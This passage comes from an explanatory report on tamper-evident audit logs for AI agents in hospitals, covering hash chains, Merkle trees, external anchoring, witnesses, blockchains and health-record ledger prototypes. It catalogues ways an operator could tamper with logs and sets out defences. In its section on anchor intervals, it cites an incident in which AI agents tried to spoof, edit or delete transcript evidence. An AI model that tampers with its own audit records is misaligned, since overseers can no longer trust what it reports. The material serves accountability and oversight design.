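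Their tree also allows a proof that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had three entries, and the log now has seven. The hospital sends her five hashes: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one each for entries 3 and 4, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. She rebuilds the old root from the first two hashes, with blanks in the empty places, and the new root from all five. If both match, the first three entries have not changed. If the hospital had altered entry 2 in the meantime, it could not find hashes that produced both roots.

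Crosby and Wallach extend the tree so that an auditor can check that a search has returned every matching entry. When the software flags an entry, for example as "order blocked by a rule check", it sets the same flag on every point above that entry in the tree and includes the flags in the hashes. An auditor who asks for all blocked orders receives the flagged entries and a summary of each branch left out. If none of those branches is flagged, she can confirm that the hospital held back no blocked orders, provided the software set the flags correctly when it made the entries.

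The Flight Recorder uses both structures. Its entries form a hash chain, and it groups them into batches, each with its own Merkle tree. Bindschaedler and colleagues then chain the batches with the formula Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁), where H is a hash function, Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t, and Rₜ₋₁ is the result for the previous batch. If someone removes a whole batch, the recorded result for the next batch no longer matches the formula.

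### Ways to tamper with a log

The table lists five kinds of tampering and how a reader might notice each, assuming the person responsible does not change the other hashes.

| Tampering | Example in the refill log | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | "54" becomes "27" in entry 2 | Entry 2 no longer matches h₂ |
| Deleting an entry | Entry 4, the approval, disappears | h₅ does not follow from entry 5 and h₃ |
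| Reordering entries | A late approval moves to before the order was sent | The hashes of the moved entries no longer match |
| Cutting off the end | Entries 4 and 5 disappear | Nothing in the remaining log |
| Showing different histories | The regulator receives a log with "54" and the lawyer one with "27" | Nothing in either log |

An AI agent may start several look-ups at once, but the chain records them in a single sequence. An investigator might then conclude that the agent read the laboratory results before the medication list, even though it requested both together. The Flight Recorder lets the software tag such entries as concurrent so that investigators don't make this mistake.

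Cutting entries off the end of a log is hard to detect because the remaining ones, say entries 1 to 3, still form a valid chain. *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data*, a thesis on secure logging, describes this as one of the major difficulties in designing such schemes. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine writes a final entry when it closes a log and then destroys the last key. An intruder who arrives later cannot write a valid closing entry at an earlier point, so a shortened log will lack one. But an agent's log may stay open for months, and until it closes, a reader needs to know how many entries to expect in order to detect a cut.

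To show different histories, the hospital keeps two versions of the log that share their early entries and then diverge. Both pass every check, so the regulator and the lawyer would discover the difference only by comparing their latest hashes. Crosby and Wallach therefore require everyone who submits an event to forward the signed root they receive to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. The auditors then ask for proof that the roots belong to one consistent log. Not every auditor has to check every root, but if the log's keeper knows that nobody will check a particular root, it can change the entries behind it without risk of detection.

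In another proposal by Schneier and Kelsey, two machines periodically exchange their latest hashes, and each writes the other's hash into its own log. If the hospital and the pharmacy did this at every order, the hospital could not rewrite Monday's entries without contradicting the pharmacy's log. This would give much less protection if the same administrator controlled both logs, since the administrator could rewrite both.

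### Testing the Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested which layers of their system catch which kinds of tampering. They generated a log of 10,000 synthetic events and tampered with it at ten positions, eight spread through the interior and two at the very end. They repeated this with five versions of the recorder, each adding one layer to the last. Plain JSON and the structured entries without hashes caught nothing. The other three versions gave these results:

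| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, Merkle trees and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Different histories | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The 90% figure comes from a single run, in which the chain detected changes at nine of ten positions. It missed the change to the last event in the log, because no later event's hash could expose it. The Merkle layer caught that change too, because the recorder had saved the event's hash when it closed the batch. The 10,000 events divided evenly into batches of 100, so the last event was in a finished batch. In daily use, the newest entries may be in an open batch, which the Merkle layer does not yet cover.

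The 100% figures apply to edits that leave the later hashes unchanged. According to the paper, the chain caught a change to the next-to-last event because the last event still contained the old hash. If the test had recalculated that hash after the edit, it would have matched the changed event. An operator who controls the log can recalculate all the later hashes and the Merkle trees after an edit, and the altered log will pass every internal check.

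The prototype took a median of 48.2 microseconds (millionths of a second) to record an event with a hash chain, so at that speed an operator could re-seal all 10,000 entries in about half a second. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, on an open-source logging package for AI agents, acknowledges the same weakness. The package's developer, Brian Kuan, proposes that an outside party regularly store the number of entries and the latest hash.

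The Flight Recorder test also relied on outside evidence to detect different histories. The researchers recorded one history with anchoring, then created a second version with a separate recorder. Both versions looked valid without the anchored roots, but every batch root in the second version differed from the anchored one.

### What the protection costs

The Flight Recorder slows an agent down very little. With every layer switched on, Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain JSON logging, an increase of about 27 microseconds. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event, an increase of 240. The paper's abstract overstates the overhead by presenting the totals, about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, as what the system adds.

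The structured entries account for most of the extra storage, but hashing takes most of the time. The structured entries alone took 6.0 microseconds, less than plain JSON, and adding the hash chain raised this to 48.2. About one event in a hundred takes much longer because it closes a batch. The slowest 1% of events took around 4 milliseconds when the system built a Merkle tree, and around 30 when it also prepared a signed blockchain transaction. The researchers note that a working system could submit the transaction in the background while the agent carries on.

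These tests ran on one computer, mostly with synthetic events. A check with 38 real events from a coding agent showed a smaller increase, about 14 microseconds. None of the tests involved an EHR or a hospital network. Also, 512 bytes would not hold a copy of the screen shown to the doctor.

Some designs do more work for each action. Nian and colleagues report a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each action before it runs and then writes a tamper-evident record. That is about 300 times the delay the Flight Recorder adds, but a doctor waiting for a refill request to appear would not notice either one. Volume is also unlikely to be a problem. On a single processor core, Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second, and 10,500 when it passed the signing to other hardware.

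### After a break-in

All of these methods protect entries that the software wrote before an attacker took control. Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect entries written afterwards, because the machine will log whatever the attacker wants. The Flight Recorder has the same limit.

It can be hard to tell when an attacker took control of the machine that keeps the log. The attacker may leave the old entries alone and let the machine continue to log, so that nothing looks wrong. Schneier and Kelsey add that a careful attacker could write entries about a fake attack hours after the real one. Investigators would then trust several hours of entries that the attacker controlled.

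A hospital can limit how much an intruder can change by sending entries to another machine as the software writes them. Schneier and Kelsey regard this as the better solution wherever a fast, reliable connection is always available, and they intended their own scheme for machines without one. The copies would preserve everything logged before the break-in, but new entries would be only as reliable as the machine that sent them. If an intruder had taken over the agent's server on the Sunday before the refill, all five of Monday's entries could be false and every hash would still match.

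## What anchoring outside the hospital adds

A hospital that keeps its own log can delete an entry and recalculate every hash after it. In the refill case, suppose the hospital's own staff set up the look-up that passed only the eGFR of 54 to the model. When the patient falls ill, an administrator deletes step 2 and rebuilds the chain. The table uses g for the new hashes.

| Position | Original log | Rebuilt log |
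|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient requests a refill: h₁ | Patient requests a refill: h₁ |
| 2 | Agent reads eGFR 54: h₂ = H(entry₂, h₁) | Agent proposes metformin: g₂ = H(entry₃, h₁) |
| 3 | Agent proposes metformin: h₃ = H(entry₃, h₂) | Clinician approves: g₃ = H(entry₄, g₂) |
| 4 | Clinician approves: h₄ = H(entry₄, h₃) | Agent sends the order: g₄ = H(entry₅, g₃) |
| 5 | Agent sends the order: h₅ = H(entry₅, h₄) | |

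The rebuilt log passes every check, so the hospital could claim that the agent never looked at a kidney result and blame the agent's vendor.

Suppose that at 09:30 on the Monday of the refill, the hospital had sent a checkpoint to an outside organisation. A checkpoint consists of the number of entries in the log and the latest hash, in this case 5 and h₅. The patient's lawyer gets the checkpoint from that organisation and recalculates the hashes of the log that the hospital gives her. The rebuilt log has only four entries from that morning. If the administrator adds a harmless fifth entry to match the count, the last hash still won't be h₅, and nobody knows a practical way to find other entries that produce it.

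The outside organisation must be independent of the hospital. As Help Net Security notes in its article on the halo-record logging package, a checkpoint store run by the operator proves nothing to the operator's customers. The argument is correct, although the package's developer has a commercial interest in it because he plans to sell an independent checkpoint service.

### What an anchor proves

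*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), an untested design proposal, states that anchoring guarantees the hash existed no later than the anchor time. The anchor time is when others can first verify that the outside party or ledger has recorded the hash. This may be some time after the hospital sent the hash. If the anchor time is 09:30 and the log still produces h₅, all five entries existed in their present form by 09:30.

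Anchoring does not prove when the agent acted. The agent's software could have written entry 2 at 09:29 and dated it 09:14, and the anchor would be the same. According to *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an entry can be backdated by at most the interval between checkpoints plus the time the outside party takes to confirm one. With hourly checkpoints and a five-minute delay, that is 65 minutes.

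A hospital can also show that an entry was added to the log after a certain time. To do this, it writes the outside party's signed reply into the log as a separate entry. Every later hash then depends on that reply, which nobody could have predicted, so the software must have added the later entries after the reply arrived.

An anchor does not prove cause either. The log may show that the agent read the value of 54 before it proposed the order, but not that the value influenced the proposal. The recorded order of events can also be misleading if several agents send their hashes straight to a blockchain. Brömme notes that their sequence can depend on fees, batching and delays, and recommends that a gateway number the events first.

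### Timestamping authorities

A timestamping authority is an organisation that signs hashes together with the time. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out how this works. For the refill log, the steps would be:

1. The hospital sends h₅ to the authority.
2. The authority checks that the hash has the right length, adds the time and a serial number, and signs the result. This signed result is the timestamp token.
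3. The hospital stores the token with its log.
4. The lawyer recalculates h₅ from the entries, compares it with the hash in the token and checks the authority's signature.

The authority never sees the entries, and the token does not name the hospital. The lawyer has to trust the authority to keep accurate time and protect its signing key. Someone who stole the key could issue tokens with any date, so the lawyer could no longer rely even on genuine tokens signed with it. To guard against this, Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, or that the hospital get a second token from another authority.

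A timestamping authority does not compare one request with the next, so on the Monday of the refill the hospital could obtain tokens for two versions of its log, one with "54" and one with "27", and decide later which to produce. Rewriting the log after the patient falls ill is harder, because the new token would have an October date. But if the hospital holds the only copy of the September token, it can discard it. The lawyer would notice only if she knew that the hospital should have a token from that day.

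### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list that anyone can check for later changes. The best-known example lists website certificates, which browsers use to confirm that they have reached the right site. Site owners can search it for certificates issued in their name without permission.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes a log whose operator returns a signed promise to add each submitted certificate within a fixed time. The operator then adds the certificate to a Merkle tree and regularly signs the tree's root, along with the number of entries and the time. Anyone can ask for proof that the tree contains a particular certificate, or that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one.

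A hospital could submit its checkpoints to a public list, though it could not publish its patients' records there. If it submitted two conflicting checkpoints for the same morning, both would be on the list, where a regulator could find them.

The operator of the public list is the weak point, because they could show one version to the regulator and another to the lawyer. Laurie and colleagues therefore say that users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

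### Independent witnesses

A witness is an organisation that keeps the last checkpoint it accepted and compares each new one with it. In Mih's proposal, an early draft for an internet standard, a checkpoint also includes the previous checkpoint's entry count and hash. The witness checks that these match its records, then checks a short proof that the new log extends the old one without changing it. This proof is similar to the one that Crosby and Wallach devised for growing logs.

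If the hospital deletes step 2 after the witness has accepted the 09:30 checkpoint, it cannot produce a valid proof for the next checkpoint. Mih's draft requires the witness to refuse to sign and to treat the failure as evidence of tampering, not as an error to retry. The witness would therefore detect the deletion at the next checkpoint, perhaps long before anyone sued. If the hospital instead kept the true log for the witness and gave the lawyer a doctored copy, that copy would not match the witness's records.

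The witness receives only hashes and entry counts. The counts reveal how busy the log is, so a hospital that considers this sensitive could add dummy entries.

A hospital might still try to show different histories to different witnesses. A message on the mailing list of Sigsum (2022), a transparency-log project, says that a witness's signature shows only that nobody has presented a conflicting history to that witness. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, therefore lets users require a minimum number of them. If the hospital has three witnesses and the lawyer requires two signatures, two conflicting histories would need four signatures. At least one witness would have to sign both histories, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

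### Permissioned ledgers

A permissioned ledger is a blockchain kept by a fixed group of known organisations. The hospital, the EHR vendor, the agent's vendor and a regulator could each hold a copy of the list of checkpoints and approve additions under agreed rules. The hospital could not change the list alone, but a large enough group of members could change it together.

The lawyer therefore has to consider which interests the members share. In the refill dispute, each vendor would like to show that the other was at fault, which makes it harder for them to agree on a false history. But all three companies might prefer to hide a fault that affected many patients. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest permissioned ledgers where cost matters and nobody needs to settle disputes with outsiders. That advice seems too restrictive if a regulator holds a copy of the ledger.

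### Public blockchains

Anyone can read a public blockchain and submit entries to it. The Flight Recorder anchors a batch of entries as follows:

1. The recorder closes a batch of, say, 100 entries and calculates Rₜ from the batch's Merkle root, Mₜ, and the previous batch's result, Rₜ₋₁.
2. The software sends a signed transaction containing Rₜ and a pointer to the previous result. The transaction goes to a smart contract, a small program that runs on the blockchain.
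3. The smart contract stores both values with the batch number, the sender's account and the time.
4. In a dispute, the hospital gives the lawyer the entry, the hashes she needs to work out Mₜ, and Rₜ₋₁.
5. She calculates Mₜ and then Rₜ, compares the result with the value on the blockchain, and checks that the pointer matches the previous anchor.

The lawyer can check the anchor without asking any company to vouch for it. She has to trust that the blockchain will keep running and that nobody can reverse old transactions. She also needs to know which smart contract and account belong to the hospital, because the hospital could anchor a false history from another account. It has to publish these details beforehand, for example in a signed statement. If the hospital anchors two results for the same batch from its published account, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

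Hashes can also be anchored in Bitcoin. OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard* describes a free service whose servers pay the transaction fees. Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, explain that users first receive an incomplete proof file and have to update it after the hash reaches the blockchain. According to the IETF draft *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), waiting for the hash to reach the blockchain typically adds hours, and further blocks must then confirm the entry. This delay would be acceptable for a dispute that begins three weeks later.

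### Cost and the interval between anchors

Ethereum, the public blockchain that Bindschaedler and colleagues used for their estimates, charges for transactions in gas, a unit of computing work. The researchers measured an average of 91,800 gas per anchor over 100 transactions on a test network. For 100,000 log entries in batches of 100, the calculation is:

- 100,000 ÷ 100 = 1,000 anchors
- 1,000 × 91,800 = 91.8 million gas
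- 91.8 million × 30 gwei (billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency) = 2.754 ether
- 2.754 × $2,500 = $6,885

The same anchors would cost about $2.30 on a secondary network, which processes transactions separately and records them on the main chain in bulk. This estimate assumes a gas price of 0.01 gwei. The anchors use the same amount of gas on either network, so the 3,000-fold saving comes entirely from the difference in assumed gas prices, and actual prices fluctuate. The researchers describe all their dollar figures as illustrative.

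Smaller batches cost more but leave less time to rewrite entries before the next anchor. The table gives the researchers' estimates for 100,000 entries, assuming the agent creates one entry per second.

| Entries per batch | Time to fill a batch | Anchors | Main chain | Secondary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | 2,000 | $13,770 | $4.59 |
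| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | About 8 minutes | 200 | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | 100 | $689 | $0.23 |

If the log received one entry per second all year, anchoring it in batches of 100 would cost about $2.2 million on the main chain and $720 on the secondary network. Anchoring once per hour would cost about $60,000 a year on the main chain or $20 on the secondary network, however many entries the log received.

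A refill agent may work much more slowly than the table assumes. If it created 20 entries an hour, a batch of 100 would take five hours to fill, and until then an administrator could rewrite any entry in the batch. The hospital could avoid such a long wait by closing each batch after a fixed time, even if it isn't full.

The right interval between anchors depends on who might alter the log. In the refill case, the hospital had no reason to delete step 2 until the patient fell ill three weeks later, so a daily anchor would have been enough. An intruder or an agent might act within minutes. Brömme cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which investigators found attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence.

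Brömme proposes anchoring high-impact events, such as approvals and calls to outside systems, immediately and collecting routine ones in batches. The refill agent could anchor steps 1 to 4 before sending the order to the pharmacy. Bitcoin would be a poor choice for this because the order might have to wait for hours.

The hospital could also deliberately delay an anchor to give itself more time. A blockchain outage has the same effect, because the agent keeps working. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that someone has to check whether anchors arrive regularly. Mih's draft makes this easier by requiring operators that publish checkpoints to declare a maximum interval. If the hospital had promised hourly checkpoints and the witness received none between 09:00 and 15:00 on the day of the refill, the lawyer would have good reason to ask why.

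### Whether a hospital needs a public blockchain

The argument for a public blockchain has three premises:

1. The operator could rewrite the log.
2. A single outside keeper could fail, or collude with the operator.
3. The parties have not agreed on a keeper in advance.

The hospital in the refill case has the means and a motive to rewrite its log. This is a reason to anchor the log, but any independent anchor would do.

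Relying on a single keeper also carries risk. Someone might steal a timestamping authority's key, or a witness that depends on the hospital's fees might overlook a failed check. The hospital can reduce this risk by using two authorities or several witnesses. A public blockchain spreads trust more widely, although Bindschaedler and colleagues note that many secondary networks depend on a single operator to order transactions. If that operator fails or blocks an anchor, users can submit the anchor through the main chain.

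The hardest premise to defend for a hospital is that the parties have not agreed on a keeper for the log. A hospital normally has contracts with its EHR vendor and the agent's vendor, and those contracts could name a keeper. A regulator could also require one. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves write that a transparency log or timestamping authority "may dominate on cost and simplicity" where the parties have agreed on auditors.

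The patient, however, has not signed any of these contracts and may distrust a keeper the hospital chose. A public blockchain would help her because the hospital cannot control it, but a witness appointed by the regulator would also help.

Using a blockchain still requires agreements. The hospital must tell others which account it uses, and the parties must arrange who keeps the entries and who may see them. They could name a witness in the same agreement.

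The Flight Recorder experiment supports anchoring in general more than it supports blockchains. Of the five versions the researchers tested, only the one with blockchain anchoring let a neutral outsider verify the log. But the other four had no outside keeper, and the researchers did not compare blockchain anchoring with a timestamping authority or a transparency log.

Several independent witnesses seem the better choice for a hospital with ordinary contracts, because they would detect a rewritten log at the next checkpoint. A public blockchain is more useful when agents from organisations with no prior relationship deal with each other. For example, if a patient's AI assistant asked the hospital's agent for a refill, the two sides might never have agreed on who should keep the log.

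### What the anchor does not keep

An anchor contains too little data to restore a lost log. Each Flight Recorder anchor holds only a 32-byte hash and a pointer. If the hospital destroys the only copy of step 2, the anchor can reveal the loss but not whether the agent read 54 or 27. A witness couldn't recover the reading either, because it never had the entry.

If the lawyer had the other four entries, she could try different versions of step 2 until one produced h₅. She would have to guess every field exactly, including the time. (Because people can test guesses in this way, even a hash may count as personal data.)

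The hospital must also keep the data needed for its proofs. It can recalculate the hashes for an entry's Merkle proof from the whole batch, but not if it has lost some of the other entries and their hashes.

The hospital could give encrypted copies of its entries and proofs to an archive or one of the vendors. The parties should agree on this before a dispute begins, since a hospital accused of negligence has little reason to help the other side find evidence.

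### Renewing proofs over decades

A proof made in 2026 may not be convincing in 2056, because signing certificates expire and researchers find weaknesses in hash and signature algorithms. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) is a standard for archives that may have to keep signed data for 30 years or more. It describes two ways to renew a timestamp before it becomes unreliable.

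The simpler method, timestamp renewal, works when the authority's certificate is about to expire or its signature algorithm is becoming weak. The archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new timestamp for the hash, signed with a stronger algorithm. The new timestamp shows that the old one existed while it was still trustworthy. The archive does not have to open any patient records.

The other method, hash-tree renewal, is necessary when the algorithm used to hash the records becomes weak. Someone might then be able to create a false entry with the same hash as the real one. A new timestamp on the old root would not help, because both entries would match that root. The archive must read every record, hash it again with a stronger algorithm, and get a new timestamp that covers the records and their old timestamps.

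The amount of data need not be an obstacle. An agent that created one 512-byte entry per second for 30 years would produce about 480 gigabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Stored copies of screens and model inputs would take much more space. The archive must also keep every entry in exactly its original form, even if the hospital replaces its EHR several times.

A public blockchain may preserve a SHA-256 hash for decades, but if SHA-256 becomes weak, that hash will no longer identify one particular log. Before that happens, the hospital would still have to hash its records again with a stronger algorithm and anchor the new hash.

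A transparency log may shut down while a hospital still needs it. In the design by Laurie and colleagues, an operator should keep a log running until all the certificates in it have expired or appear in other logs. Medical records may have to last much longer than website certificates, so a hospital would need its own copies of the proofs and signed roots.

Choosing stronger algorithms now can postpone the first renewal. *tlog checkpoint*, a specification for signed checkpoints, recommends ML-DSA-44, a signature algorithm designed to withstand quantum computers. Mih advises witnesses to keep every checkpoint they receive, so that someone who steals a hospital's signing key years later cannot replace the history the witnesses hold.

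## Blockchain audit systems built for health records

Health services and researchers have applied hashes and shared ledgers to medical records for about a decade. Of the projects described here, only Estonia's went into national use. The others are prototypes, designs or plans that were never carried out. The projects also protect different records. One logs requests to see a chart, while others hold only patients' permissions or an AI model's documentation, so the patient's lawyer can't tell from the words "blockchain audit trail" whether a system could settle the refill dispute.

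Heston, who argues for blockchain audit trails in 2026 commentaries, asks what such a ledger stores, who holds copies, and who can change its rules. The lawyer would want an entry or hash for step 2 on the ledger, a copy outside the hospital's control, and rules that the hospital cannot change alone.

Heston supports his case with a survey of 309 physicians, in which about 87% used their national health record but only about 56% judged its data protection adequate. Neither figure measures distrust of audit logs. The survey answers don't distinguish doctors who think too many people can open a chart from those who suspect administrators of editing the log, and a tamper-evident log would help only with the second concern. The other 44% may also include doctors with no firm opinion.

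The argument for a shared ledger is stronger when hospitals exchange records. Kask, Klementi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Maintaining Data Integrity in Electronic Health Records with Hyperledger Fabric* that each hospital has to trust the others to follow the agreed rules about who may enter data. Outside auditors visit periodically but usually cannot check every transaction as it happens. With a shared ledger, every hospital could run that check itself.

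### Estonia, DeepMind and MedRec

In 2016 the foundation that then ran Estonia's national health record agreed to have Guardtime, a security company, protect the records of about a million patients. The records stay in ordinary databases, and Guardtime's system collects hashes of the records and of their access logs. Every second, it combines these with hashes from other customers into a tree and adds the tree's root to a running chain. The company also publishes hashes from that chain in newspapers.

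Guardtime calls this a blockchain, though it works more like the timestamping service that Haber and Stornetta proposed in 1991. One vendor runs it, which would be a weak answer to Heston's second question if the hashes were not also printed in newspapers. Neither Guardtime nor the Estonian state can alter the printed hashes in copies kept by libraries around the world. Most public accounts of the system come from the company and the government, which both have an interest in presenting it as a success.

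DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, announced its Verifiable Data Audit in March 2017. It was then processing patient data for the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, to run an app that warned clinicians of acute kidney injury. It faced heavy criticism over how much data it had received. The planned ledger would record each use of a piece of data and the reason for it. An entry might show, for example, that software had checked a blood test against the health service's formula for detecting kidney injury. An investigator would want much the same record for step 2 of the refill.

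Ben Laurie, a designer of Certificate Transparency, was one of the two people who announced DeepMind's project, and the ledger was to use the same kind of Merkle tree. DeepMind did not want a public blockchain because it expected hospitals to check the ledger. The project seems never to have reached routine use. DeepMind's health team moved to Google, which said in 2021 that it would retire the app.

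MedRec, which Azaria, Ekblaw and colleagues at MIT presented in 2016, used smart contracts on a private version of Ethereum to store patients' permissions, pointers to data in each provider's database, and hashes to show whether the data had changed. The participants' computers would hold copies of the blockchain, and medical researchers would help run the network in return for anonymised data. MedRec remained a research prototype. In the refill case, it could have shown that the hospital had permission to use the patient's laboratory results, but not which result the agent read.

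Later projects have mostly stopped at the same stage. *Blockchain-Based Dynamic and Revocable Consent for Secondary Health Data Use* (Phuyal, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies from 2020 to 2025 on systems that record whether patients allow others to reuse their data, for example in research. Only a small subset reported a real deployment or a test with users. Most kept health data off the ledger and favoured permissioned ledgers run by health institutions.

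The review also found little evidence that these systems can enforce a patient's withdrawal of consent. The ledger records the withdrawal, but each hospital's own software still has to stop releasing the data, so a hospital could keep sharing the chart after the withdrawal is recorded. Few studies measured how long it takes for the sharing to stop.

### A prototype tested on one laptop

Ullah, He and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain-enabled EHR access auditing*, built a system for researchers who want patients' records. The patient owns the data and can charge for access. A request goes through these steps:

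1. The researcher registers a name, an identifier and a blockchain account.
2. She requests a record and states her purpose, the period, her location and the session.
3. A smart contract checks her registration, the details of the request and the available funds.
4. The contract compares her purpose with the permitted ones and announces that it has granted or denied access.
5. If the record turns out to be illegitimate, another contract can revoke the payment.

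Each transaction on the blockchain includes the sender, the recipient and a digital signature. From these transactions, the system then produces a shorter log that lists the user, the record, the purpose, the time, the outcome and whether the request complied with the policy.

The researchers tried several requests that the contracts should reject. One user had not registered properly, another asked outside the permitted session, and a third asked for a record that did not match the request. A fourth had registered for research but tried to get data for clinical treatment. The contracts rejected all of these requests. This is useful evidence that the code applies its rules, which can be tested well in a laboratory.

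The evidence on speed is much weaker. The researchers ran their code on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, using two local test networks and one public one. For 100 "iterations" of each task, they generated times at random within chosen ranges to imitate the variety of real users. Registration times, for example, fell between 881 and 992 milliseconds. The histograms therefore reflect the researchers' own inputs, and 100 clinicians using the system might produce quite different times.

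Refusals for a wrong session time were the most common event in the simulation. The researchers take this to indicate that many users tried to get in at the wrong time, but the simulation had no real users. A chart also shows the computing load rising with the number of transactions, but this is because the researchers calculated the load with a formula that adds a fixed amount per transaction.

The researchers plotted their system's response time against results from two earlier papers and called it "notably superior". They do not describe testing all three systems on the same machine with the same requests, so the difference could come from the equipment. They also write that no earlier work had used smart contracts for EHR audit trails, but their own literature review lists a framework by Adlam and colleagues that did.

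The cost of granting access is also uncertain, appearing as $3.24 in one table, $6.24 in another and $0.25 in the text. The $0.25 figure is consistent with the amount of ether given beside it. At $3.24, a hospital would pay $324,000 to record 100,000 accesses, because each access needs its own transaction. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated $6,885 for anchoring the same number of log entries in batches of 100. Both totals depend on the prices assumed, but batching would save money whatever the prices were.

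The paper also offers a security proof, but it assumes that most participants are honest, that the programmers have implemented the policies and the audit trail correctly, and that the blockchain withstands attack, which leaves very little to prove. Ullah and colleagues list as future work a threat model, which describes the attackers the system must resist and what they can do.

A hospital considering this design would need to test it with the contracts connected to its EHR and staff using them through a busy week, including when the network is slow and a doctor needs a chart urgently. The trial should also have an administrator open a chart directly in the database, since a contract can log only the requests that reach it. The prototype's access data cannot replace this trial, because the researchers could not obtain real access logs and made synthetic ones.

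### Anchoring the documents behind an AI model

A model card is a document that describes an AI model's purpose, training data, performance and limits. In *SMART*, Lohachab, Jung and colleagues (2026) designed a model card for clinical AI and a blockchain record of its history. The blockchain holds a hash of the card, its current status and an entry for each step, such as review, publication or withdrawal. The card is kept in ordinary storage, where a hospital can download it and check it against the hash.

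The smart contracts give developers, reviewers and publishers different powers. A developer can create a card but cannot approve it from the same account unless the administrators have given that account both roles. A published card cannot return to draft. If the developer changes the model substantially, the old card is withdrawn and a new one points back to it, so a hospital can check which version was current on a given date.

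Lohachab and colleagues tested the system on a public test network for Polygon, an Ethereum-compatible blockchain. Across 748 successful transactions, each account performed only the operations its role allowed. Median gas use per operation ranged from 352,722 to 852,399, roughly four to nine times that of a Flight Recorder anchor. This matters less for model cards than it would for an agent's log, because a card may change only a few times a year.

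In the most informative test, the researchers assumed that the system's operator was hostile. They tried five attacks using the operator's privileges, and the contracts blocked four. In the fifth, the operator granted a role to another account and successfully used that account to forge an action, but the blockchain publicly recorded the grant. Someone reading that record could discover the attack if they also knew that the new account should not have the role.

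For the comparison, the researchers assumed a conventional system in which one operator controls the application, the database and the logs. That operator can delete the history, so the conventional system failed every test that applied to it. The researchers did not compare SMART with a conventional database that sends its checkpoints to independent witnesses, which would have been a stronger baseline.

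Their main example was a card, with illustrative contents, for a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. The card listed the developer's claimed accuracy as 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and the independently validated figures as pending. Lohachab and colleagues cite a sepsis model for which Epic, the developer, reported 0.76 to 0.83 but an independent study found 0.63. A hash would preserve either figure, whether or not it was accurate.

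A SMART card for the refill agent would not contain the look-up from that Monday, but it could still help the patient's lawyer. Suppose the published card warned that the agent sometimes missed recent laboratory results, and the publisher later replaced it with one that omitted the warning. The blockchain would still hold the old card's hash and a record of its withdrawal, so anyone who had kept a copy of the old card could prove what it said.

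### Who governs a ledger shared by hospitals

The design by Kask and colleagues comes closest to a ledger that hospitals would run together. It uses Hyperledger Fabric, software for permissioned ledgers. When a doctor enters a record, her hospital's system hashes it, encrypts the hash and submits it. A smart contract verifies her identity and looks her up in a register of health workers, and the other hospitals' computers repeat the check. An ordering service puts the approved transactions in sequence, and every hospital adds them to its copy.

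The hospital waits until then to send the record itself to a decentralised storage network, which splits it among many computers, and to delete its temporary copy. When a patient views her record, this triggers similar checks, so the ledger records that too. Kask and colleagues leave the evaluation to future work. They work at an Estonian university, but their design is separate from Estonia's national system.

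The answers to Heston's questions differ sharply between these three designs:

| Design | What the ledger stores | Who holds copies | Who can change its rules or roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ullah and colleagues | Access requests, purposes and decisions | The computers of the chosen blockchain network | The contract's owner, who can appoint other owners |
| Kask and colleagues | Encrypted hashes of health records | Every member hospital | The members, who must all agree to the smart contracts |
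| Lohachab and colleagues | Hashes of model cards and their review history | The computers of the chosen network, or a single institution | Whoever has the power to grant roles |

Having many copies of a ledger doesn't make them independent. Suppose five hospitals join a ledger and all rent their computers from the same EHR vendor. One of the vendor's administrators may be able to change all five copies. The lawyer should ask whether any one person's password, or any one company's instruction, could alter every copy. If so, the five copies give her no more protection than one. SMART allows an institution to run its blockchain on a single computer for internal use, which again makes the institution the only keeper of its own history.

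Copies of the log held under one contract can still be independent if the parties run their own machines and keep their own keys. But the contract may give them a shared reason not to report problems, or let the hospital dismiss a member that objects. A regulator or patients' organisation with its own copy would be harder to pressure, especially if the hospital did not pay for it.

Fabric's ordering service, which sets the sequence of transactions, uses a method called Raft by default. Raft can handle computers that crash but not ones that behave dishonestly. A vendor that runs the ordering service alone could therefore delay a transaction or leave it out, even though every hospital has its own copy of the ledger.

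Control over the rules is easy to overlook because a rule change can leave every old entry intact. If the members accept a software update that stops the ledger from recording failed look-ups, every existing hash still matches, but the log contains less evidence from that day on. Requiring all members to agree helps only if somebody at each hospital reads the update. The members could also record each version of the rules on the ledger, with the date and the names of its approvers, so that an investigator knows what the system should have logged at the time.

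### Whether any of them records an AI agent

None of these systems records the actions of AI agents in live care. DeepMind's would have come closest because it was meant to log what software did with patients' data, but that software applied a fixed formula and did not choose its own steps. MedLog records calls to AI models in clinical use, but it is a logging format, not a blockchain system.

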